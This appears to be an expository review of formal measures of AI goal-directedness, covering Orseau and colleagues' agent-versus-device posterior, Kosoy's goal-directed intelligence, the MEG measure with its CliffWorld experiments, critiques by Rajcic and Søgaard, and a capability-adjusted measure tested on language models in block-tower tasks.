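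The tie arises because the observer allows error rates up to 1. Excluding rates above one half would break the tie, but that is a normative assumption that does not come from the ten runs. With four directions the tie is not exact, because mistakes are then spread over three wrong moves.

### The gridworld tests

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each balloon is a possible goal. A device detects which of six kinds of cell is ahead of it (wall, empty or one of the balloons) and stores which of four moves it made last, so there are 24 contexts. Even without random errors, there are $4^{24}$ possible devices, or about 280 trillion.

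The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the observed moves. The description with the lower value is the better explanation, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
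| To the blue balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 (92.1 if goals cannot change) |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds are hundreds of millions to one against the system being an agent when it follows the circling path, and about 900 to one in favour when it takes the direct path to the magenta balloon. The detour to the blue balloon takes 66 steps where 36 would do, but the system still counts as an agent because that balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there.

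Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reaction, turning right whenever there is a wall ahead, explains the system's path along the walls without any intention, such as wanting to avoid walls. That seems right, though their list of goals contained four balloons and nothing about walls, so the agent description had little chance of being the better explanation.

For the path that changes direction midway, they used a *switching prior*, which lets the agent drop one goal for another. The probability of a switch at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, so switches become rarer over time. If the agent never switches, the prior lengthens its description only slightly, by at most about 4.6 units over 100 steps. Without the prior, the device description explains the path better, because the path is a poor attempt at reaching any one balloon, but adding the prior makes the agent description much the better of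 the two. This seems a sensible addition because people often change their minds on the way somewhere, but a model that allowed frequent changes could fit goals to almost any path.

The random path has a 0.92 probability of coming from a device. This is a weak result because both descriptions fit the path poorly. Giving each direction a probability of one quarter would produce a description length of 138.6, which is shorter than either. The calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is correct, so it favours the better one even when both are poor.

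The experimenters chose these paths themselves, so the tests show that the method matches their intuitions in fairly clear cases. The experimenters suggest comparing its results with human judgements more widely. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes another limitation, that all the tests used small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

### The thermostat and the choice of prior

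Orseau and colleagues also consider a Solomonoff prior over devices and another over utility functions, because outside the gridworld the observer does not start with a list of four goals.

This makes the informal examples more precise. "It wants to reach the ground" is a very short description of a falling stone, but it fits every path that ends on the ground. A goal that also specified the parabola would have to include roughly the content of Newton's law. AlphaGo's policy network plays well even without searching ahead, so a system can be purely reactive and still count as an agent. But describing the network by its goal, "it wants to win", saves bits only for an observer who can work out good moves from the rules of Go, because someone who knows the rules but can't play can predict very little from that goal.

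Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Suppose the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" each take 20 bits to describe, and both predict the same behaviour. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then one half. It falls to 1/9 if the goal takes three more bits than the rule, and rises to 8/9 if the rule takes three more than the goal. Changing the universal machine can easily shift a description's length by more than three bits. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't help decide between the two descriptions, since they always predict the same behaviour.

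The same difficulty affects systems that are much more sophisticated than thermostats. A universal machine can run a program that takes a utility function and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Orseau and colleagues call this program an *interpreter*. If it is $c$ bits long, every agent description of $\ell$ bits is also a device description of about $\ell + c$ bits. It follows that

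$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})} \le 2^{c}.$$

With an interpreter of 10 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 1,024 to one. On a machine with planning built in as a basic instruction, $c$ might be 1, and then the odds could never exceed two to one, however long one watched a chess champion play. Solomonoff's mixture is attractive because it soon predicts any computable behaviour almost as well as the correct program would, but this is a drawback here because the device mixture soon predicts agents well too.

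The bound limits the odds that a system is an agent only from above, and regular mistakes can push those odds down without limit. Suppose an agent in a four-direction world makes the same kind of mistake on every tenth move. An $\epsilon$-greedy description treats the mistakes as random and needs about 0.63 bits per move, or about 630 bits over 1,000 moves. A device description can include the same goal and the exact pattern of mistakes. Specifying the pattern takes extra bits only once, and the description then predicts every move. With enough data the system counts as a device, although it pursues its goal as steadily as it did at the start. Human biases are partly regular, so this would be a serious problem for applying the method to people.

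Orseau and colleagues suggest using the *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for running time. Planning is slow, so devices that contain an interpreter lose most of their weight. But the agent descriptions are still not penalised for planning time, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of a utility function from $2^{-\ell}$ to, for example, $2^{-2\ell}$. For a 20-bit goal, this reduces the weight by a factor of about a million. Nothing in the theory favours that factor over a larger or smaller one.

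They do not regard dependence on the observer as a flaw. Their probability is explicitly subjective, and they would even allow a prior that reflects the observer's knowledge and computing power. This fits the intentional stance, which, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, implies that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. An observer-dependent answer is less satisfactory for someone who wants to learn about the system itself.

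### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition asks for more than a short description in terms of a goal. It also requires that no simple policy serve the goal equally well. A policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$, which represents the agent's beliefs about its environment, such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

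$$K(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g.$$

"At least as well" means that the expected utility of $\pi'$, calculated with $U$ and $\zeta$, is no lower than that of $\pi$. The left side is the complexity of the competing policy. On the right, $K(U)$ is the complexity of the goal, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ is a penalty for the beliefs, which measures how far $\zeta$ departs from a standard simplicity prior $\zeta_0$, here the Solomonoff prior. The penalty is at most about 10 bits if the beliefs leave the standard prior a weight of one in a thousand, and infinite if they rule out something the standard prior allows. The remaining term, $g$, is the complexity that the goal and the beliefs don't account for.

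Suppose that describing a goal takes 200 bits, describing the beliefs takes 50, and the simplest policy that does as well as $\pi$ takes 1,000. Then $g$ is at least $1000 - 250 = 750$. Shah's contrived utility function, which rewards whatever $\pi$ does, gives a difference of about zero, because it contains a description of $\pi$ and is therefore about as complex as $\pi$ itself. The analogous trick with beliefs, claiming that the agent expects a disaster whenever it departs from $\pi$, fails because the complexity of $\zeta$ is also subtracted.

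A reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that $g$ could never be large. The reader argued that a few lines of code can turn any deterministic policy into a contrived reward function of this kind, and a few more can turn the function back into the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward function and is why her measure rules it out, but that other reward functions may be much simpler than the policies that maximise them. Her reply seems correct, because the definition depends on the best explanation of a policy, and a bad explanation that exists for every policy doesn't prevent a better one from existing.

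The definition also counts against the reading that an agent is trying to achieve the opposite of what it achieves. If a chess champion is trying to lose, almost any policy does at least as well at losing, including "resign at once". That policy can be described in only a few bits, so $g$ is negative. Kosoy's measure therefore includes the normative assumption that an agent must be good at getting what it wants.

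$g$ can never exceed $K(\pi)$, since $\pi$ does as well as itself. A thermostat's whole policy is short, so it scores close to zero, as does the mouse. With Orseau and colleagues' method, the thermostat is a borderline case that a few bits can decide either way, but here it has too little complexity for any goal to explain.

High complexity is not enough, though. A table of a million random moves has a complexity of about a million bits, but the only goal that picks out exactly those moves is presumably about as long as the table. Kosoy conjectures that a random process is unlikely to produce a policy whose $g$ is much higher than the complexity of the process.

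### Counting computation

There is a stronger objection than the wrapper. "The best policy for the goal $U$ and the beliefs $\zeta$" is itself a description of a policy. If a program can find that policy, then

$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a general planning program, much like the interpreter above. A policy could then never be much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. This is the same reasoning by which Armstrong and Mindermann bounded the complexity of a policy by that of its planner and reward.

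For this reason, Kosoy first proposed a *bounded* version, in which the complexity of a policy includes computation. It treats a policy as a finite-state machine. A circuit computes the machine's next state and action, and a program outputs the circuit. The complexity $C(\pi)$ is a weighted sum of the length of the program, the memory that the program and the circuit need, and the logarithms of their running times. Kosoy compares running the program to training a neural network, and running the circuit to using the trained network. In the definition of $g$, $C$ then replaces $K$, and $\zeta_0$ becomes a prior that penalises computation as well as length.

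Because of the logarithm, searching for an answer adds about as much complexity as storing it. A program can open a lock with a 20-bit code by containing the code, which takes 20 bits, or by trying all of the roughly one million combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. In this version, a goal can have much lower complexity than the policies that achieve it, because checking whether the lock is open is much easier than finding the code. An agent gets a high $g$ by achieving goals of this kind.

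Kosoy later realised that the *unbounded* version, which uses only Kolmogorov complexity, also makes sense. The objection assumes that a program can find the best policy, but no program can do this for the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable even though each hypothesis in it is computable. Computable policies can approximate the best one and reach arbitrarily high values of $g$, but only an uncomputable policy can have an infinite $g$. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff prior.

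Changing the universal machine changes the unbounded $g$ by at most a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity. The Legg-Hutter score lacks this stability. The bound on the change in $g$ is useful for agents with a $g$ in the thousands but not for a thermostat, because the constant may be larger than every other quantity in the calculation.

In 2023 Kosoy restated the measure as the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*:

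$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\right).$$

The minimum again covers all policies that do at least as well as $\pi$, and the supremum selects the most favourable explanation. The beliefs must now be the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine $M$, and the description length of $M$ together with the goal replaces the two separate description lengths. Kosoy suggests reading $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Much about $g$ is unknown. For example, a policy with $n$ internal states can score at most on the order of $n \log n$, but it is an open problem whether any such policy comes close to that bound.

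A reader of this version pointed out that a very capable agent may have a low score. A program that searches explicitly for the best actions can be short, and a few extra bits can greatly extend its search. Ten bits can specify a number $k$ of about 1,000, and a fast-growing function such as the Ackermann function turns $k$ into an enormous number of search steps. The reader estimated, by a heuristic argument, that the resulting planner has a $g$ of only about $2c + \log k$, where $c$ is the length of the basic search program. Kosoy agreed that this matters and said she regards the unbounded measure as a toy model. A realistic measure would have to penalize computation, as her first version did.

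### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

Kosoy set out to learn how far behaviour alone can reveal whether a policy is goal-directed and what its goals are. Along with the first version of her measure, she conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, which goes against Armstrong's claim that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Suppose that two explanations, $(U,\zeta)$ and $(\tilde U,\tilde\zeta)$, both give a policy a goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$. According to the conjecture, if $g$ is high enough, the best policy for the second explanation is also nearly the best for the first:

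$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\tilde\pi^*}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\pi^*}[U] - \epsilon.$$

Here $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi^*$ are the best policies for the two explanations, and $\epsilon$ is any small number chosen in advance. The required $g$ may depend on $\epsilon$ and on the first explanation.

A critic objected that this would not reveal the agent's utility function, since different functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that she did not need the function itself, only behaviour that serves the unknown goal. If the observed agent already acts perfectly, copying it is enough. The interesting case is an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows, when the observer has more. This case resembles that of the mouse given extra time to choose. In the same exchange, she said that her formal statement was probably false, though some other version might be true.

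In her 2023 version, she fixes the beliefs and considers the ideal case, a policy that is exactly AIXI for two computable utility functions. She conjectured that the two functions must then be *locally equivalent*, meaning that near any given infinite history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This is also false as stated. If the agent never chooses a certain action, we can change the utility of everything that could follow it to 0, the lowest possible value, and the agent still has no reason to choose it. Its policy is therefore optimal for both the original and the changed function, although they differ greatly after that action. Skalse and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary reward learning.

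This counterexample affects only futures the agent avoids, and a weaker conjecture could exclude those futures. Another reader constructed two utility functions that are not locally equivalent but share a very simple best policy. That policy has almost no goal-directed intelligence, so the example does not show what happens when $g$ is high. Kosoy still thinks some version of the conjecture may hold, but nobody has proved one.

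Kosoy points out that even a proof for the ideal case would leave a practical problem. An observer could identify the agent's goal exactly only when $g$ is infinite, but such an agent is already optimal, so no planner could do better. When $g$ is finite, a better planner is possible, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel its gains.

### Competence and computability

Kosoy's measure, "goal-directed intelligence", combines having a goal with being good at achieving it. A chess beginner may want to win as much as a champion does, but a short program plays as well as the beginner, so the beginner's $g$ is low. Orseau and colleagues' method penalises poor performance less. It gave the system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon a high probability of being an agent, because the system's moves still fitted that goal better than they fitted a set of reactions.

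Another difference between the two approaches is that the posterior is uncomputable with Solomonoff priors, but can be computed in the gridworld because the observer chose short lists of goals and contexts beforehand. Once the observer has worked out the best moves for each goal, the gridworld posterior takes little computation. The remaining work grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of steps, and the switching prior multiplies it by 50 because the calculation then tries 50 separate error rates.

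The unbounded $g$ is also uncomputable, because showing that a policy has a high score requires showing that no short program does as well, and no general procedure can do this. Expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior cannot be computed for the same kind of reason. The bounded version avoids these obstacles in principle, but Kosoy lists the difficulty of computing it as an open problem.

Until mathematicians supply the definitions he asks for, Levine points to an AI system's *time horizon*, the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. Researchers can measure this from the system's performance on benchmark tasks, without defining what a goal is.

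## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Good performance is weak evidence of a goal when almost any behaviour would perform well. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure how much a goal helps an observer predict what a system does, compared with guessing at random. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Like the agents-and-devices posterior, MEG quantifies the intentional stance, but it compares goal-based predictions only with random guessing, not with predictions from mechanical rules.

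### The calculation, step by step

The starting point is a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. The network also specifies the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its parents. The mouse's world has three variables: the side the cheese is on ($S$), the mouse's move ($D$) and whether the mouse gets the cheese ($T$). Arrows run from $S$ to $D$, because the mouse sees the cheese, and from both $S$ and $D$ to $T$.

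A *causal influence diagram* is a network of this kind in which the observer marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A policy supplies the probabilities of the decisions, which the diagram does not specify. To test the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, the observer marks $D$ as a decision and adds a utility $U$ that depends on $T$, with $+1$ for cheese and $-1$ for no cheese. The utility is part of the observer's hypothesis, so the observer does not need to find it inside the mouse.

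MacDermott and colleagues next work out what an agent with this goal would do. To allow for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones, they consider every expected utility that some policy can attain, which for the mouse means every number from $-1$ to 1. For each one they take the most random policy that attains it, because this assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average of $-\log \pi(d \mid s)$ over the actions taken, which is 0 when the action is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when a fair coin decides between two actions.

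For example, a mouse could get an expected utility of 0.6 by finding the cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. The average entropy of its choices is then 0.34. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides has the same expected utility but an entropy of 0.50, the highest possible for that utility. When there is only one decision, the most random policy with a given expected utility is always Boltzmann-rational, which means it chooses each move with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0 for a mouse that tosses a coin, infinite for one that never errs and negative for one that tends to avoid the cheese.

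The observer then picks the policy from this family that best predicts the real behaviour, scores it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actions taken, and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the family of most random policies, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for the parents of $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of available actions.

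For the mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, the best prediction is the policy with $\beta = \ln 2$, which also succeeds with probability 0.8. Its score is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Uniform guessing scores $\ln\tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$. A perfect mouse has a MEG of $0 + 0.69 = 0.69$. (MacDermott and colleagues label the predicting policy with the number 0.8 where their notation calls for its expected utility, which is 0.6.)

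*Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten typical runs of the 0.8 mouse favour the policy with $\beta = \ln 2$ over the random policy by about 7 to 1, and ten runs of the perfect mouse favour perfect play over the random policy by 1,024 to 1.

### What the score does and does not register

Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any number except 0 leaves MEG unchanged, because the same policies remain the most random among those with the same expected utility. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that MEG adapts, lacks this property when a known utility function is put directly into the exponential, with no $\beta$ to adjust. The perfect mouse's moves then get an average log-probability of $-0.13$ when cheese is worth $\pm1$ and $-0.018$ when it is worth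 $\pm2$, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because the units changed.

Even multiplying the utility function by a negative number leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so regularly is no accident either. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random.

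MEG lies between 0 and the sum of $\log |D|$ over all decisions. The uniform policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely the best or the worst scores the maximum. Since the maximum grows with the number of decisions, scores are comparable only between systems that face the same decisions. For example, a mouse that makes ten separate choices and gets 80% of them right scores 1.9, well above a perfect mouse with one choice.

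MEG is also 0 whenever the decisions have no causal influence on the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, which predicts behaviour no better than uniform guessing. For example, a mouse cannot be goal-directed towards sunny weather by this measure, because its decisions do not affect the weather.

In a Markov decision process, the definition has a further consequence that makes the measure easier to understand. When the utility function is known, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility $u$. The best-fitting $\beta$ is the one at which the predicted agent earns exactly $u$, and the formula then reduces to

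$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \sum_D \log|D| - H_{\max}(u),$$

where $H_{\max}(u)$ is the highest entropy of any policy that earns $u$. For the mouse this is $0.69 - 0.50$. So MEG is the amount of randomness that an agent has to give up in order to do as well as the observed one. The lopsided mouse that always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right also gets 0.19, since it also earns 0.6.

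The score doesn't depend on how complicated the policy is. A thermostat that always takes the single best action for keeping the room near its setting gets the highest possible score for that task, though it scores close to zero on Kosoy's measure. A reflex and a calculation that produce the same actions get the same score.

### When the observer does not know the goal

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases, the observer chooses a set of *target variables*, and MEG is the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. For the mouse and the variable "gets the cheese or not", the observer needs to check only three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese,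 or is indifferent.

The targets can include things that the agent cannot influence, as long as they also include something it can. This matters for agents that follow instructions. Suppose an owner names a ball or a stick with equal probability, and the dog always fetches the one named. If the only target is the object fetched, the dog scores 0 because it brings each object half the time. If the instruction is also a target, "bring what was named" becomes a possible goal and the dog scores 0.69.

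MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about *pseudo-terminal goals*. These are means to an end that look from outside like ends in themselves. Suppose that every connection in the diagram between the decisions and a target $T$ runs through some intermediate variables $M$, so that once $M$ is known, the decisions carry no further information about $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_M(D).$$

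The proof gives each value of $M$ the utility that it leads to on average:

$$U^M(m) = \sum_t P(T=t \mid M=m)\,U^T(t).$$

Because these probabilities do not depend on the policy, every policy has the same expected utility under $U^M$ as under $U^T$. Any prediction that can be made from a goal about $T$ can therefore also be made from a goal about $M$, so the best score for $M$ is at least as high as the best score for $T$.

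Suppose a mouse chooses between two levers. The right lever releases cheese nine times in ten, and the left lever once in ten. By MEG, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards pressing the right lever as towards getting cheese, so an observer can't use MEG to tell whether it likes the cheese or the lever. This no longer holds if a light that the mouse can see determines which lever releases cheese. A mouse that is good at getting cheese then switches levers with the light, so it shows no consistent preference for either.

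MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a goal about next week can always be detected as a goal about tomorrow too, provided that the description of tomorrow includes everything through which the agent can affect next week. An observer therefore need not wait a week for evidence of the goal.

### The algorithm and the CliffWorld experiments

With many decisions in a row, computing the most random policies requires looking ahead. In a Markov decision process, *soft value iteration* does this by working backwards from the last step:

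$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac1\beta \log\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(s',a')\big)\right].$$

The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)}$. In ordinary planning, the value of the next state is the value of its best action. Here the logarithm of the sum replaces that maximum, and it also rises when many actions are good.

To find $\beta$, the algorithm compares the expected utility of the observed policy with that of the predicted one. It raises $\beta$ if the observed policy has the higher expected utility and lowers it if the predicted policy does. The mouse's observed policy has an expected utility of 0.6. The predicted policy has an expected utility of 0 at $\beta = 0$ and 0.76 at $\beta = 1$, and the algorithm settles at $\beta = 0.69$. The prediction score has a single peak as a function of $\beta$, so the algorithm can't get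 stuck at a wrong answer. For a perfect agent, $\beta$ grows without limit, but the score still converges.

If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function, usually a neural network, at the same time. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is $+10$ in the goal square, $-10$ on the cliff and $-1$ elsewhere. The unknown-goal version searched over utility functions of the agent's position.

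In one experiment, they made the agent err more and more often by replacing its optimal policy with $\epsilon$-greedy ones:

| Error rate $\epsilon$ | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0, as they should, apart from a tiny rise in the true-reward score at the end. More surprisingly, at an error rate of 0.1, some other utility function predicts the agent's moves far better than the reward for which the underlying policy is optimal. A likely reason is that MEG for a known reward depends only on how much reward the agent earns, and a few random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of it. Another utility function can fit the squares that the agent visits.

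The other experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier, by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the true reward decreases as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score falls overall but rises again between three squares and four. In the top row, the best-fitting function scores below the true reward, which suggests that the search missed better functions.

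The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks as though it wants only those squares, and a goal that narrow is harder to achieve by accident. So MEG gives a higher score to a goal narrower than the one the agent was optimal for.

### Limits of the measure

The choice of variables has the largest effect on the score. If the targets include the agent's own actions, and the observer allows any utility function of them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. But the score is misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed towards something that nobody thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set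 of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goals.

MEG also depends only on behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. Suppose two mice behave identically except at the first door, where one enters a maze in which it always finds the cheese and the other enters a maze in which it wanders at random. Their policies differ in one choice, but their scores can differ by any amount if the mazes are long enough. For the same reason, MEG can't distinguish a goal that would still predict behaviour in new conditions from one that happens to fit the old ones.

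An observer can estimate the system's side of the calculation from recorded behaviour, but must be able to run other policies in the same environment to find the most random policies. The calculation may also be intractable with many variables, and CliffWorld is very small.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure such as MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with variations on the mouse example. MEG handles some of these variations better than they suggest.

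In one variation there is no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and MEG gives every policy a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and conclude that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They address the score in a footnote, replying that 0 is also the highest available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal, which seems right when the mouse's moves make no difference.

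A harder version of this case is a mouse that follows a misleading smell to an empty corner. It seems to be looking for cheese, but it still scores 0 because the diagram describes the real world. The score would be positive if the observer drew the diagram the mouse seems to believe in, where the smell leads to cheese. This requires attributing beliefs to the mouse as well as a goal, as McGregor and colleagues do, but MEG doesn't specify which beliefs to attribute.

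Rajcic and Søgaard also consider replacing the mouse with a stone. They concede that MEG may already handle this case, because the MEG of a thing with only one possible action is at most $\log 1 = 0$. They are less sure about replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The mouse's choices still lead to different states, so they suspect that the result depends on how one draws the diagram and what counts as affecting the utility.

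The score for ending up in the black hole is 0 on any such drawing, because the proof relies only on all policies having the same expected utility. If the target also includes the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69. But that score is for a different goal, and would be reasonable for a mouse that cared about the side.

Their objection about *granularity* is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? Adding one more condition to a goal always produces another candidate goal. MEG can separate such candidates if the environment offers choices between them. Suppose there are four doors, one leading to cheddar, one to brie and two to nothing:

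| Mouse | MEG for "any cheese" | MEG for "cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Takes cheddar and brie equally often | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The scores correctly treat the second mouse as fond of cheese in general. The first mouse gets a higher score for wanting cheddar, but it might want any cheese and find the cheddar door nearer, as the CliffWorld agent headed for the nearest goal squares. Moving the doors around would help with this doubt, but others would remain, such as whether the mouse wants the cheddar's taste or its protein, until somebody thinks of a test that separates them. This objection remains because the observer can only compare goals that are already on the list.

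In the last variation, two mice look for the same cheese, and each watches the other while both choose at once. The arrows between their decisions form a loop, which a causal influence diagram does not allow. If they compete, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about it in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard review game-theory methods for such cases and find that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

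The loop comes partly from how the situation is described, since two simultaneous choices can't each depend on seeing the other. If the mice take turns, the arrows run forward in time and the loop disappears. An observer can then treat one mouse's actual policy as part of the other's environment and calculate MEG as before, without solving the game, even if the mice have to solve it. But this doesn't account for a rival whose policy would have been different if it had faced a different kind of mouse. The most random policies in the calculation belong to mice that the rival never faced, so the calculation may use the wrong reactions to them. The objection therefore still has some force for agents that model each other, apart from the computation required.

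These cases support a narrower conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard draw. Once the diagram, the target variables and the class of utility functions are fixed, MEG has a definite value that any two observers must agree on. But there is no such agreement about how to fix them, so MEG can't establish what *the* goal of a system is. MacDermott and colleagues claim only the result that is conditional on these choices, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions openly.

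They propose observing how behaviour develops when many agents interact in realistic simulations, instead of trying to detect goals. They suggest looking for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This avoids attributing mental states, but someone still has to decide what the agents are persisting at, which brings back part of the granularity problem.

### Not trying and not being able

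A mouse with a weak sense of smell may do its best and find the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse with a perfect nose may also succeed 80% of the time because it doesn't much care. Both have a MEG of 0.19, since for a known goal the score depends only on how well they do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, MEG among them, for ignoring differences in capability in this way. (Tom Everitt is a co-author of both papers.) They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

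$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

$V_{\text{actual}}$ is the total reward the agent earns on average, $V_{\text{random}}$ is what a random policy would earn, and $V_{\text{able}}$ is the most that any policy with the agent's abilities could earn. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 indicates that the observer has underestimated the agent's abilities.

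For both mice the numerator is $0.6 - 0$. The weak-nosed mouse could earn at most 0.6, so its score is 1. The other mouse could have earned 1, so its score is 0.6. If there is no cheese, the numerator and denominator are both 0 and the score is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard expect this approach to help with the stone and the black hole, but the score is undefined there too, whereas MEG is 0.

The hard part is finding out what an agent could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that split into smaller ones. They separately test the ability that each smaller task requires, then simulate how well an agent with those abilities would do on the whole task.

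In the *Information Gathering* task, a language model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the highest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times. Each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of sixteen readings is off by about 0.2 cm.

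In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. The simulation takes the errors from this test, adds them to the true heights and stacks the two blocks that then appear tallest. With four blocks, the total height averages 15 cm for two random blocks and about 17 cm for the tallest two. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's real towers 16.4 cm, the score is $1.4/1.8 \approx 0.78$.

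There were three other tasks. In *Cognitive Effort*, the model was given the heights and had to work out two towers as nearly equal as possible. In *Plan and Execute*, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. In a combined task, the model was again not given the heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest. They used 30 runs for each task and number of blocks, and 10,000 simulations for each setting.

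Most models did not fully use their abilities. They consistently took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a suboptimal tower without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a prescribed tower but did no better than other models at *Plan and Execute*, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task, though neither solved it perfectly.

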